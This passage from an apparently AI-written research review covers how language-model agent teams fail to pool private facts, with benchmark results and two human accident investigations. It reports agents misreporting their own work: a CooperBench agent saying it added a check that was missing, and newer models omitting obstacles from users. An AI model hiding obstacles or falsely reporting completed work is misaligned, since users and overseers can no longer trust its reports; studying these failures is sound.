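(1 − c) × γ > c × a, or equivalently c < γ / (γ + a)

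For example, with γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the minority grows if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

Discussion helped less in settings where c was further above this threshold, as the model predicts. When the experimenters made agents always state the majority's answer, nearly all the benefit of discussion disappeared. Of the four language models, only GPT-4o-mini did better when agents were forced never to hide disagreement. The other three, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answer in public and in private.

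Agents that answered honestly could still withhold evidence. Mansuri and colleagues found that models that reason before answering tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold clues that contradicted it. Stasser and Titus proposed the same bias for people. Reasoning models were also more likely to privately adopt the majority's answer, and discussion helped them more when reasoning was switched off.

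The loss can be much smaller when the shared facts don't point to a wrong answer. In *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026), Wan, Wu and colleagues split reliable medical and disaster reports among agents. In two comparisons with full information, this lowered the group's accuracy by only 7% and 12%, but the agents' combined record of the facts was about 34% worse in both. Many questions didn't depend on the missing facts, so the group could answer correctly despite losing information it might need later.

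Better direction and training can both help groups pool facts. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used a controller that can ask the agent that has spoken least for an unshared fact. Their groups sometimes did better than groups with full information, so the full-information score is not always an upper limit.

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) trained groups on HiddenBench-style tasks over five generations. It compared each group with a set of separate agents that had the same total computing budget, and counted the set as correct if any agent was right. Before training, the groups scored 15 percentage points below the separate agents. They scored 6 points above them after the first generation and 23 above after the fifth. Single agents with only their own facts scored below 18% throughout, so the improvement came from pooling facts. The size of the gain is less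 certain, because the 200 test tasks were also used to select models during training.

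## Household and building tasks: ignored constraints and misrouted messages

A fact that arrives late in a discussion can still change the vote, but in a house or on a building site, a partner may already have carried an object to the wrong room. The names of the three failures in the warehouse example come from EnactToM, a benchmark that tests language-model agents in simulated homes. Juneja and colleagues built 300 tasks, nearly three quarters of them for three agents and most of the rest for two. All agents in a task read the same general description, such as an instruction to get the house ready for an inspection. Each agent also receives private facts, such as which rooms it can't enter or which cabinet an object belongs on.

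Every task has forbidden rooms and a limit on messages. In 57% of tasks, each agent can message only certain others, so a fact may have to pass through a third agent. The private facts never include advice on whom to tell or when. Half the tasks are purely cooperative. In the other half, which Juneja and colleagues call mixed, agents also have private goals.

### A planner that treats knowing as an action

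A language-model agent wrote the tasks, and two other models judged their quality. A standard planner, which searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, checks whether each task has a solution. Such planners have no built-in way to represent what an agent knows, so the goals need translating first.

In the worked example, a bowl has to end up on a table, a cabinet has to be open, and agent 0 has to know that agent 1 knows where the bowl is. Agent 1 is in the room with the table and has two messages. The translation has three parts:

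1. Each piece of knowledge becomes a marker that is on or off, such as "agent 1 knows the bowl is on the table" or "agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows this".
2. Observing becomes an action. Once the bowl is on the table, agent 1 can observe it, which turns on agent 1's marker.
3. Informing becomes an action that uses up one message. Agent 1 can turn on a marker for agent 0, but only if its own marker is already on.

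The program then finds a plan. Agent 1 places the bowl, observes it, tells agent 0 where it is, and tells agent 0 that it knows this. Somebody also opens the cabinet. (In practice agent 0 would learn both facts from one message, so the planner's count is on the cautious side.)

However, a plan may pass this check by fitting the message budget even though real agents would need another message to carry it out. The planner knows every secret, and nothing in the example requires an agent to learn which cabinet is right before opening it. The full-information run doesn't solve this problem, because agents that already have all the secrets have little need to send messages. Juneja and colleagues do allow some slack by giving agents twice as many turns and messages as that run used.

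A run succeeds if all the physical conditions hold at the end. Knowledge goals don't count towards success and only supply the questions that agents answer afterwards. A task with a depth of 3 has a question with three nested K's, but agents might be able to complete the task with much less reasoning about each other.

### Three failures, turn by turn

In one logged failure, three agents have to put a picture frame on the right cabinet. Agent 0 knows that the right one is cabinet 43 in the kitchen, but it can't enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows that the frame is in the closet, but it can't enter the closet. Agent 2 can enter both rooms but knows neither fact.

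For the first four turns, agent 0 moves between rooms looking for the frame and another object, and sends no messages. On turn 5, agent 1 guesses that the frame belongs on cabinet 40 and asks agent 2 to fetch it and put it there. Agent 2 does this by turn 10, then asks agent 1 whether the other jobs are done. On turn 13, agent 1 uses its last message to confirm that everything is complete. Agent 0 does not name cabinet 43 until turn 16, when too little time remains to move the frame.

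Juneja and colleagues attribute the failure to agent 0, which didn't foresee that agent 1 would guess. But agent 1 also contributed by passing its guess to agent 2 as an instruction, which agent 2 had no reason to doubt. Agent 1 later confirmed a result it couldn't check.

In the second log, agent 1 asks agent 0 on turns 8 and 9 to put a bowl on a kitchen counter. Agent 0 replies on turn 10 that it can't enter the kitchen and that agent 1 will have to do it. This wastes two messages, but it's unclear whether agent 1 could have known about the restriction. According to the commentary on the log, the restriction was in the agents' shared context, but the description of the benchmark lists room restrictions among the private facts. If agent 1 had no access to the restriction, its request still ignored a partner constraint in the sense used here, but agent 0 had also withheld the fact that would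 have prevented the request.

Another log has a clearer case. An agent that can't enter the living room asks its partner to place a pair of spectacles there, but the agent is holding the spectacles itself. Instead of handing them over, it leaves them on the wrong piece of furniture elsewhere.

The third failure is a misrouted message. Of the four agents, only agent 3 knows that a glass belongs on table 18, and it can message only agent 1. On turn 8 it tries to send the table number to agent 0. The software blocks the message and returns an error that lists agent 1 as the only possible recipient. On turn 10 agent 3 writes to agent 1, but about a chest that needs closing. On turn 12 it tries agent 0 again and is blocked again. Agent 1 never receives the table number. The second attempt to reach agent 0 is hard to attribute to poor theory of mind, because agent 3 only had to remember an error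 message from four turns earlier to avoid it.

### The audit of 40 failures

Juneja and colleagues read 40 failed runs and classed 37 of them (93%) as breakdowns of epistemic coordination. They report 7 cases of withheld information, 4 of misrouted messages, and 8 of "epistemic chain breakdown", in which an agent does something but a teammate who should know about it never finds out. The other 18 of the 37 presumably involve ignored partner constraints or private goals, but the audit gives no count for either.

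The chain breakdowns may not explain why runs failed. In the logged example, agent 1 opens a fridge on turn 3 and never tells anyone. For the fridge, physical success requires only that it is open, so agent 1's silence can't have caused a physical failure. Near the end, agent 1 reports that the team still needs to find a bottle, and the missing bottle is a more likely cause.

In some cases, an agent's private goal conflicts with the shared one. In one, the team needs a fridge to be open and agent 1 privately needs it closed, so agent 1 announces that it will close the fridge and then does. This contradicts the benchmark's description, which says that private goals don't directly conflict with the shared one. But such conflicts don't explain the low scores on the harder tasks, because models succeeded in about 5% of runs on both cooperative and mixed tasks.

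A log can show that a message came late, but not that the run would have succeeded had the message come earlier. Researchers could test this by restarting a failed run from the same point with the missing message added. The audit includes no such reruns, and it doesn't report whether a second reader would have classified the failures the same way.

### Acting and answering questions

Seven models attempted each task three times. On the hard set, no model completed any task in all three runs, although the models answered 45.0% of the belief questions correctly on average. The completion measure is stricter because it requires success in all three runs, while the belief score is an average over single runs. The table uses single-run averages for both.

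| Model | Standard tasks: completed | Standard tasks: belief questions | Hard tasks: completed | Hard tasks: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
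| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| Average | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

Some runs of the last three models are missing and count as failures, so these models' scores may be too low. On the hard tasks, the like-for-like comparison is 5.2% against 45.0%, or 0% against 16% if both measures require success in all three runs.

Juneja and colleagues describe each set as containing 150 tasks, but the percentages also show that the models attempted fewer. Gemini Pro completed 12.5% of the standard tasks in all three runs, which is 5 tasks out of 40 but would be 18.75 out of 150. The other overall percentages also fit 40 tasks per set, 22 cooperative and 18 mixed, and the printed standard errors match 120 runs per model instead of 450. With 40 tasks, a model that could reliably complete 7% of such tasks would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of reliably completing none of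 them.

Even so, the few successes on the hard tasks look like luck. The seven models succeeded in 44 of 840 runs, spread over 42 different model-task pairings. Only two pairings succeeded twice, about what we would expect if every run had the same 5% chance.

On the standard tasks, both Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered belief questions correctly, GPT-5.4 did equally well on both, and o3 was better at answering. These results show no general gap between acting and answering. On the hard set, the average completion rate was 13 points lower than on the standard set, but average accuracy on belief questions was 26 points higher. Each task has its own questions, so accuracy probably rose because the hard set's questions are easier. Agents answer after the run has ended, so a correct answer doesn't show that they knew the fact in time to use it.

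The way the tasks were selected would tend to produce this pattern. The model that wrote the tasks was given earlier ones as examples, and GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek had failed to complete 90% of these examples for the hard set and 80% for the standard set. According to an appendix, a model with partial information also had to fail each new task. These filters select for failures to act but not for failures to answer questions. The hard set is therefore useful for finding coordination failures, but not for estimating how common they are. The standard set is also somewhat selected.

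### Three views of one structure

The agents in *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) have to combine several partial views of the same object, whereas in EnactToM a single missing fact often decides the outcome. Three "directors" guide a "builder" in stacking coloured blocks on a three-by-three grid. Each director sees one wall of the target structure. A block that covers two cells can look long to one director and short to another, who sees only its end. The builder sees the current structure but not the target, and it makes one move per turn for 20 turns.

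Fifteen models took turns as directors, and GPT-4o-mini was always the builder. To keep the builder's planning from affecting the result, software offered it up to five moves that would bring the structure closer to the target. The builder then only had to recognise which of these the directors wanted.

Gemini 3 Flash made the most progress, scoring 0.675 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mistral-7B, a small open model, came second with 0.631, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.285. The eight open models averaged 0.525 and the seven proprietary ones 0.387, even though a grading model rated the proprietary models higher on both their private reasoning and their messages.

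The difference seems to come from requests to remove blocks. About 95% of the moves the software recommended were placements, but teams directed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to remove something on nearly 40% of turns. Nath and colleagues suggest that a director with a good grasp of its own wall notices more apparent mistakes and asks for more corrections. Three directors may each ask for a different correction, and each request may be sensible by itself. Together, though, the requests ignore a partner constraint, since the builder can make only one move per turn.

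Across the 15 models, excess removals account for 61% of the variation in progress. Adding a score for how well directors used their unique view raises this by only 2 percentage points. That fits the explanation, but 15 models are too few to establish a causal chain. The builder may also have misunderstood the more elaborate messages, and the same model, GPT-4o-mini, did the grading, with no human check. These results therefore don't yet show that better communicators make worse teammates. The most common error was also spatial, with the team choosing the wrong layer for a block.

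Having to communicate in detail does not always reduce performance this much. *Blocks, Bots, and Bottlenecks* describes a benchmark set in the game Minecraft, where performance fell by up to 15% when a task required clear and detailed messages. *CRAFT* has no full-information condition, so it cannot measure this loss directly.

### Telling, asking and guessing

*Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler building task to distinguish two ways of sharing facts. Two agents sit on opposite sides of a table and have to sort four to six objects into four bins. The rules for where objects belong, such as "the bear and the cup go in the same bin", are divided between the agents, and neither knows which rules the other has. Each can reach only its own side and the middle, so they have to pass some objects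 to each other.

The researchers trained small open models to play under four sets of permissions. They also tested a checker, a program that rejects moves and messages if they break the rules of the game, repeat known information or contradict what the agent already knows. The table gives the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B in 300 new games. In every row except the last, the model wrote out its reasoning before each action.

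| What the agents may do | Success | Success with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer rules and ask for them | 58.7% | 89.3% |
| Ask, and share only when asked | 56.7% | 82.7% |
| Volunteer rules but not ask | 37.0% | 65.3% |
| Neither | 38.3% | 54.3% |
| Neither, without written reasoning | 84.7% | 94.3% |

Agents that could ask did much better than agents that could only volunteer rules. When agents could only volunteer rules, 79% of their messages were redundant, compared with fewer than 1% when they could share rules only on request. Chu and Shen also found that a question helps a sender choose the right fact.

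Two agents with different communication permissions can do worse than pairs with matching permissions. In one mixed pair, the first agent could volunteer rules but not ask for them, and the second could ask but shared its own rules only when asked, so the second agent's rules never reached the first. This pair succeeded in 41% of games with the checker, compared with 65% and 83% for the two matched pairs. The designers had built this constraint into the agents, and neither agent could fix it.

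The high score in the last row comes from trial and error. A wrong placement uses up a move but does no lasting harm, so silent agents can keep trying until everything is in the right bin. The 12 students who played with the trained agents completed every game, but they needed 1.86 times the minimum number of steps with silent agents, compared with 1.33 to 1.41 times with agents that communicated. A high success rate is weak evidence that a team has shared its knowledge if mistakes are easy to undo.

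### Seeing, sharing and predicting

When two agents work side by side, each can learn about the other without any messages. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, tested three aids on 1,000 household tasks for a robot and a simulated human, both controlled by copies of one language model:

- **Observing:** while in the same room, each agent sees what the other is doing, such as picking up an apple.
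- **Sharing:** when they meet, the software updates both agents' records of where objects are, without saying which agent supplied the information.
- **Predicting:** before choosing its own action, each agent has to predict its partner's next one.

The experiment tested four models with all eight combinations of these aids. Observing reduced unnecessary work for every model. For DeepSeek V3.2, the measure of such work fell from 38.2% to 28.1%. Sharing shortened tasks by up to 25% but hardly changed the success rates of the three stronger models. The weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, completed 54.3% of tasks with sharing alone, down from 60.9%. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect it couldn't infer why new objects had appeared in its records. It completed 62.3% with both observing and sharing.

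Requiring agents to make predictions lowered their success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. These agents mentioned their partners far more often, but this didn't help them finish the job. In 11 of the 16 comparisons they also did less unnecessary work, which suggests that they didn't simply get in each other's way. Szlatincsán and colleagues think that agents sometimes left a job undone because they expected the partner to do it. Such a plan relies on the partner acting on something it may not know.

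These results don't show that anticipating a partner is harmful in itself. The models had at most 250 tokens for each decision, so predicting the partner's actions may have displaced other reasoning. Their predictions were also poor. When Szlatincsán and colleagues stopped giving credit for naming what the partner was already doing, accuracy on the type of action fell by more than a third. Each configuration ran only once, so small differences may be noise, but the overall drop is credible because it was consistent across comparisons.

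### How many steps ahead to think

Predicting a partner can fail even if both agents know all the relevant facts. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, show this with a game in which two agents repeatedly choose A or B and score only if their choices differ. They can't communicate, but each sees what the other chose last time. The experimenters fixed how far each agent reasons:

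- A level 0 agent responds to its partner's last choice as if the partner will repeat it.
- A level 1 agent assumes that its partner is at level 0.
- A level 2 agent assumes that its partner is at level 1.

Suppose both agents have just chosen A. Two level 0 agents both switch to B, fail again, and switch back. Two level 1 agents each expect the other to switch, so both stay with A. But if one agent is at level 0 and the other at level 1, the level 0 agent switches, the level 1 agent stays, and they score in every later round. Good partners are therefore one level apart, and thinking further ahead can make things worse. A level 2 agent works well with a level 1 partner but fails with a level 0 partner, because both switch.

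Over 15 rounds, pairs of Llama-3.3-70B agents one level apart earned the maximum of 75 points, while all other pairs earned 0. In Overcooked, a cooking game in which two agents share a kitchen, pairs one level apart took about 44 to 51 steps on average to finish a soup. The other pairs averaged 84 to 100 steps, and the limit was 100.

Mu and colleagues also built an agent that estimates its partner's level from past moves. One version earned 70 to 75 points with partners at any fixed level, but 0 with a copy of itself, because both kept adjusting in the same way. A version that chose among levels partly at random earned 68 points with a copy of itself.

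The effect is less clear when more than one response will work. When the game had a third option and the model chose more randomly, pairs at unsuitable levels earned 41 to 66 points and pairs one level apart earned 47 to 74. The experiment shows that predicting what a partner will do depends on how the partner makes its own predictions. It does not test whether an agent will share a private fact, because both agents see the full situation in all these games.

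### One deficit or several

An agent may fail to use what it knows about a partner because it can't reason about the partner, or because it forgot a restriction, lost track of an object or planned a bad route. In the tabletop task, agents misapplied the placement rules in 38% of moves even when they could both ask and tell. In 11% of moves they tried to take an object from the wrong place, and in 6% they aimed for a bin they couldn't reach themselves. An agent that forgets its own limits will probably forget its partner's too. The checker raised success from 58.7% to 89.3%, mostly by catching such errors. It can't access a partner's beliefs, though it can detect repeated messages.

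The difficulty of planning over a large space can be enough to make a team fail. In *When LLM Agent Teams Fail at Topological Spatial Reasoning Under Partial Observability* (Gama, Diguet and Ranasinghe, 2026), three agents had to find and defuse bombs in a building. Every agent had the complete map and could read a public chat. Teams of o4-mini earned the maximum of 90 points in buildings with up to 16 rooms, but only 20 points with 100 rooms, under the same rules for sharing information. The larger map also took much more text to describe, and the agents had more ground to cover in the same 100 rounds, so poor route planning may not account for the entire drop.

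Agents may also talk about things they have not seen. In Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's household experiment, where dialogue reduced success, neither agent had observed 60 to 69% of the objects and places that agents mentioned. Some were invented, and others were guesses about what the agents would find. Letting agents send messages without using up a step didn't help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 71% of tasks in silence, 53% when each message used up a step and 41% when messages didn't, although it sent more than three times as many messages in the last case.

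The count of unobserved things may be too high. In one successful run, a robot reported that it had put a toy pineapple on a particular kitchen counter, and told its partner to put the toy food next to it. The robot must have seen the pineapple, the counter and the kitchen, but the count includes only two of the four things it mentioned as observed by the robot, and the other two as observed by neither agent. The basic problem is still real, since in another run both agents wrongly came to believe they had finished a task.

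EnactToM offers some evidence that deciding whom to tell is a separate difficulty. When Juneja and colleagues relaxed the rule that private facts can't include coordination advice (such as "ask agent 1 to open the fridge and pass on the result"), the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%, still under half. But relaxing the rule also changed which tasks entered the benchmark, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of advice on the same tasks.

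The evidence therefore points to several deficits, and their relative importance probably varies by model and task. EnactToM can't yet separate them, because its full-information run is used to filter tasks, and Juneja and colleagues don't report how each of the seven models would score if given all the secrets. A more direct test would give agents one kind of help at a time on identical tasks: a list of the rooms each partner can enter, a record of which messages arrived, or a program that plans routes. If the list alone prevented most impossible requests, that would indicate that the agents can reason about a partner's limits but fail to keep track of them.

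## Evidence from software teams and accident investigations

Programmers often change the same code in separate copies and combine the results later, so each has to allow for work they can't see. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recreates this situation in 652 tasks using 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents must each add a different feature to the same program. Each agent reads only its own assignment and works in its own copy of the code, but the two can message each other at any time. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The researchers checked that the features in every task can work together, so success is always possible.

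For comparison, a single agent receives both assignments. The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

Khatua and colleagues report that with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the solo rate. Newer systems do much better. *Relic* (2026) reports that the best previously released system for two equal partners completed 59% of 469 tasks, while its own system completed 79%. But a stronger model doesn't close the gap between pairs and single agents by itself. On 47 tasks, one Claude Opus 4.6 agent completed 26, an ordinary pair of them completed 13, and a pair using the Relic system completed 28.

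In a small test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is likely if each agent has its own feature and all the features have to work. If each agent succeeded independently about 83% of the time, two agents would succeed in 68.6% of tasks, three in 57% and four in 47%. The actual decline was steeper, so the larger groups probably had extra trouble coordinating.

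### Agreeing on lines but not on behaviour

A merge conflict occurs when two sets of changes overlap and the merging software can't automatically choose between them. Communication between agents reduced these conflicts for most models but did not significantly raise any model's final success rate, even though agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages.

Part of the explanation is how the experiment handled merge conflicts. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs passed all the tests in 20.4% of tasks when they could talk and 13.9% when they couldn't. If an ordinary merge failed, the software tried keeping both agents' lines, and then used a small model trained to tidy up conflicts. After these repairs, both rates were 27.9%. Talking therefore helped GPT-5 pairs mostly with problems that software could fix afterwards.

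The agents were less successful at agreeing on what the code should do. In one task, they had to extend a function that groups items in a list, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different cities, and the other had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages totalling over 3,000 words, almost entirely about who would edit which lines. The first agent correctly left its option off by default. Its partner added both options to its own copy to avoid a conflict, and reported that the capitalization option was on by default. Neither noticed the mismatch, and the task failed.

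The prompt may have encouraged this focus. It included a requirement that agents prevent merge conflicts and repeated requests for exact line ranges, but little about agreeing on how the features should behave.

Pairs of agents that sent a plan in the first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. Pairs that planned first also had fewer conflicts in seven of eight groups of tasks sorted by difficulty, so easier tasks don't explain the difference. But the researchers did not randomly assign agents to plan first, and better models may do it more often.

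Runs without conflicts also had about two planning messages for every question, compared with 1.3 in runs with conflicts. Agents that are already confused have more reason to ask, so this difference doesn't mean that questions cause conflicts. Questions helped in Peng and colleagues' tabletop experiment, which did control who could ask.

### Causes in fifty failed runs

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

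- **Wrong expectations of the partner (42%):** An agent has heard what its partner is doing but acts as if the partner weren't doing it. In one run, agent A said that it would call a function from agent B's code, and B said where it would insert the related code. A then wrote its part as though B's code would not exist, and the merge failed.
- **Broken commitments (32%):** An agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so. The check was missing from the merged code. The partner had relied on the report and couldn't inspect the other copy.
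- **Communication (26%):** One agent asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" Its partner never answered, and both continued with assumptions that might not fit together.

An unanswered question is a clear case of withheld information. But in the wrong-expectation example, the recipient got the information and failed to use it, so sending more messages might not have helped. Some broken commitments may not be coordination failures, because an agent that forgets to write a promised check could make the same mistake when working alone, and would still fail the tests.

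### Missing information and separate work

The single agent in *CooperBench* has an advantage over a pair because it reads both assignments and makes all the decisions itself. Comparing the two therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from missing information. Measuring that share would require another condition in which both partners read both assignments.

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) separates the two effects in a simpler setting. The agents write a Python class, a unit of code whose functions work on shared data. The class's constructor is the code that sets up this data, for example as a list or as a dictionary in which a program looks things up by name. The experiment used 50 classes and varied whether the constructor was visible and whether one agent wrote all the functions or two agents wrote half each. The two agents could not talk to each other. The table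 shows the average share of tests that the finished code passed, and how many percentage points each change took off that average.

| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden | Cost of hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% | 11.2 |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% | 15.3 |
| Cost of dividing the work | 15.7 | 19.8 | |

(Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.) Dividing the work lowered the score even when both agents could see the constructor, so missing information explains only part of the 31-point gap between 72.3% and 41.2%. It accounts for 11 to 15 points, depending on which change comes first.

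But these figures probably overstate the usual loss from dividing work. Chacón Sartori instructed one of the two agents always to store data in lists and the other always to use dictionaries, while the single agent had no such instruction. He argues that the opposing instructions can't explain the whole loss, because it persists when both agents see the constructor, but the agents still had those instructions in that condition. Testing a pair without them would show how much of the 15.7 points comes from dividing the work itself.

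More detailed function descriptions raised scores but did not close the gap between two agents and one. In the main experiment, two agents passed 24.6% of tests with only the functions' names and inputs, and 58.2% with full descriptions and examples as well. The single agent's score rose from 55.8% to 88.6%.

In another experiment, a third agent received the two halves and had to combine them. It passed 52.7% of tests with the minimal description and 88.9% with the full one. Adding a list of the conflicts between the halves left the lower score unchanged and reduced the higher one to 82.3%. The 88.9% score does not necessarily show that the agent combined the halves well, because it could have used the full description to rewrite most of the class itself. A single agent with that description scored 88.3%.

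### Counting types of failure

Researchers have also classified failures in agent systems that were not designed as tests of private information. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures from seven such systems into 14 types. Withheld information made up 0.85% of the labelled failures, ignoring another agent's input 1.90%, and failing to ask for clarification 6.80%, which together is less than a tenth.

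That is far below the 93% of household failures that Juneja and colleagues classed as epistemic, but they had built their tasks around private facts. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that in the systems Cemri and colleagues studied, the agents share a workspace and a central program directs them. Agents that can open the same files have fewer private facts to withhold. Withheld information is also harder to spot than a repeated step, because an annotator has to work out what an agent knew, who needed it and when.

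The annotators agreed well with one another. Three of them labelled the same 15 runs and reached a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If annotators would agree 50% of the time by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.88 means that they agreed 94% of the time. But with only fifteen runs, it is hard to check agreement on a type that makes up less than 1% of failures.

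Agreement can be much lower when annotators judge how well agents understood each other. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents had properly established the facts they relied on. Their kappa was 0.398, which would mean 70% agreement in the same example. In *CooperBench*, human experts agreed with GPT-5's labels for visible symptoms, such as duplicated work, in 48 of 50 runs. *CooperBench* does not report how well readers agreed on the deeper causes, which Khatua and colleagues assigned by hand.

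### Problems outside everyone's assignment

A team can also fail because each member assumes that checking the whole is someone else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this diffusion of responsibility in teams of Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each discharged one, the average would be at least $1,445, so no program could meet both goals.

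A single agent could write the whole program. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message each other, though all nine had access to the same files. The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs, by 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6. The differences were only 5 points for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

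Teams of Mythos Preview were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to attempt a fix when they did discover it. Across all five models, a single agent caught on average 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference fell to 4 points. They did not assign these behaviours at random, so this doesn't prove they caused the gap. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the same behaviours explained only 16% of a 12-point difference.

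Only some of these failures are epistemic coordination failures in the sense used here. A programmer that sees the program miss patients and tells nobody has withheld information. But if nobody runs the complete program, no agent knows that it misses patients, so pooling the agents' knowledge would not reveal the problem. A group chat helped some teams, but not reliably. The most reliable change was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

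An agent working for one person can withhold a fact too. OpenAI's announcement *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who isn't told about an obstacle may think the work is complete. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page titled "Blocker Deception", but an omission doesn't by itself show that a model intended to deceive.

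### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. All four aircraft belonged to the same operation, which protected Kurdish civilians and enforced a no-fly zone. The Air Force's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board (1994) reconstructed what each crew knew, and the General Accounting Office reviewed the board's work in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997).

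An Air Force radar plane (AWACS) was in contact with both the helicopters and the fighters. The helicopters called it when they entered the zone, almost an hour before the shootdown, and again when they left their first stop for a destination deeper inside. The controller who took these calls handled aircraft on their way to the zone. Another controller on the plane handled aircraft inside the zone on a different radio frequency, but nobody told the helicopters to switch, so the fighters could not hear them. The fighters' radios also jumped between frequencies to avoid jamming, which the helicopters' radios couldn't follow.

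The fighter pilots expected to be the first aircraft in the zone that day. When the lead pilot reported a radar contact, the controller for the zone replied that he saw nothing there. After a second report, the controller confirmed signals at that location but did not mention friendly helicopters. The AWACS crew's screens had earlier shown a label for the helicopters.

The fighters also sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer with the right code. The day's orders gave one code for outside the zone and another for inside, and the helicopters were still using the outside code. A separate encrypted query also failed, apart from a brief friendly reply, and the board could not establish why. The lead pilot then flew past and mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, Soviet-built helicopters that Iraq used.

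| Fact | Who had it | Who needed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly helicopters were in the zone | AWACS crew | Fighter pilots | Nobody passed it on |
| Aircraft had to change codes inside the zone | Planners and AWACS crew | Helicopter crews | Nobody corrected the code they were using |
| The second fighter pilot had not identified the helicopters | Second pilot | Lead pilot | The second pilot reported seeing two aircraft, and the lead pilot took this as confirmation |

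The helicopters' messages arrived, but people on one plane then failed to pass a fact to the pilots who needed it. This is withheld information, as in the first warehouse run. The last row of the table is closer to a problem of conventions, because the lead pilot read more into a short radio call than the second pilot had meant.

### The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999, when the spacecraft approached Mars too low. On the way, it regularly fired small thrusters to slow the spinning wheels that controlled its orientation, and each firing slightly changed its course. Software from Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft, calculated the effect of each firing and put it in a file for navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

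The agreed specification required values in newton-seconds, but the software produced pound-force seconds, each equal to 4.45 newton-seconds. A firing with an effect of 445 newton-seconds would appear in the file as 100, which the navigators would read as 100 newton-seconds. The *Phase I Report* (1999) of NASA's Mishap Investigation Board identified this mismatch as the root cause of the loss.

The numbers reached the right recipients, but the sender and recipients had no shared convention for reading them, as with the swapped coordinates in the maze task. Even if nobody knew about the mistake, the team had the information to find it. Lockheed Martin's software showed which unit it used, and the navigators knew which unit they expected, so comparing the two would have revealed the mismatch.

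The board also found failures to pass on warnings. Format errors kept the navigators from using the files for about four months after launch. Soon after the navigators started using them in April 1999, they saw signs that the data underestimated the effect of the firings. They discussed the discrepancy by email instead of reporting it through the project's formal process for resolving anomalies. The board concluded that the navigators had not effectively communicated their concerns to the spacecraft's operators or to project management. These concerns were at least partly a misrouted message, because the emails reached colleagues but did not oblige anyone to find the cause.

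The navigators also did not know that the spacecraft had a solar panel on only one side. Sunlight therefore pushed on it unevenly, and the thrusters had to fire 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. This greatly increased the effect of the error in the file.

After the last course correction, the spacecraft was supposed to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest point. During the following week, the navigators lowered their estimate to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival they lowered it again to 110. The spacecraft could have survived at about 80 kilometres, but later calculations put its actual altitude at 57. The team had discussed another correction and decided against it.

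### What failures alone cannot establish

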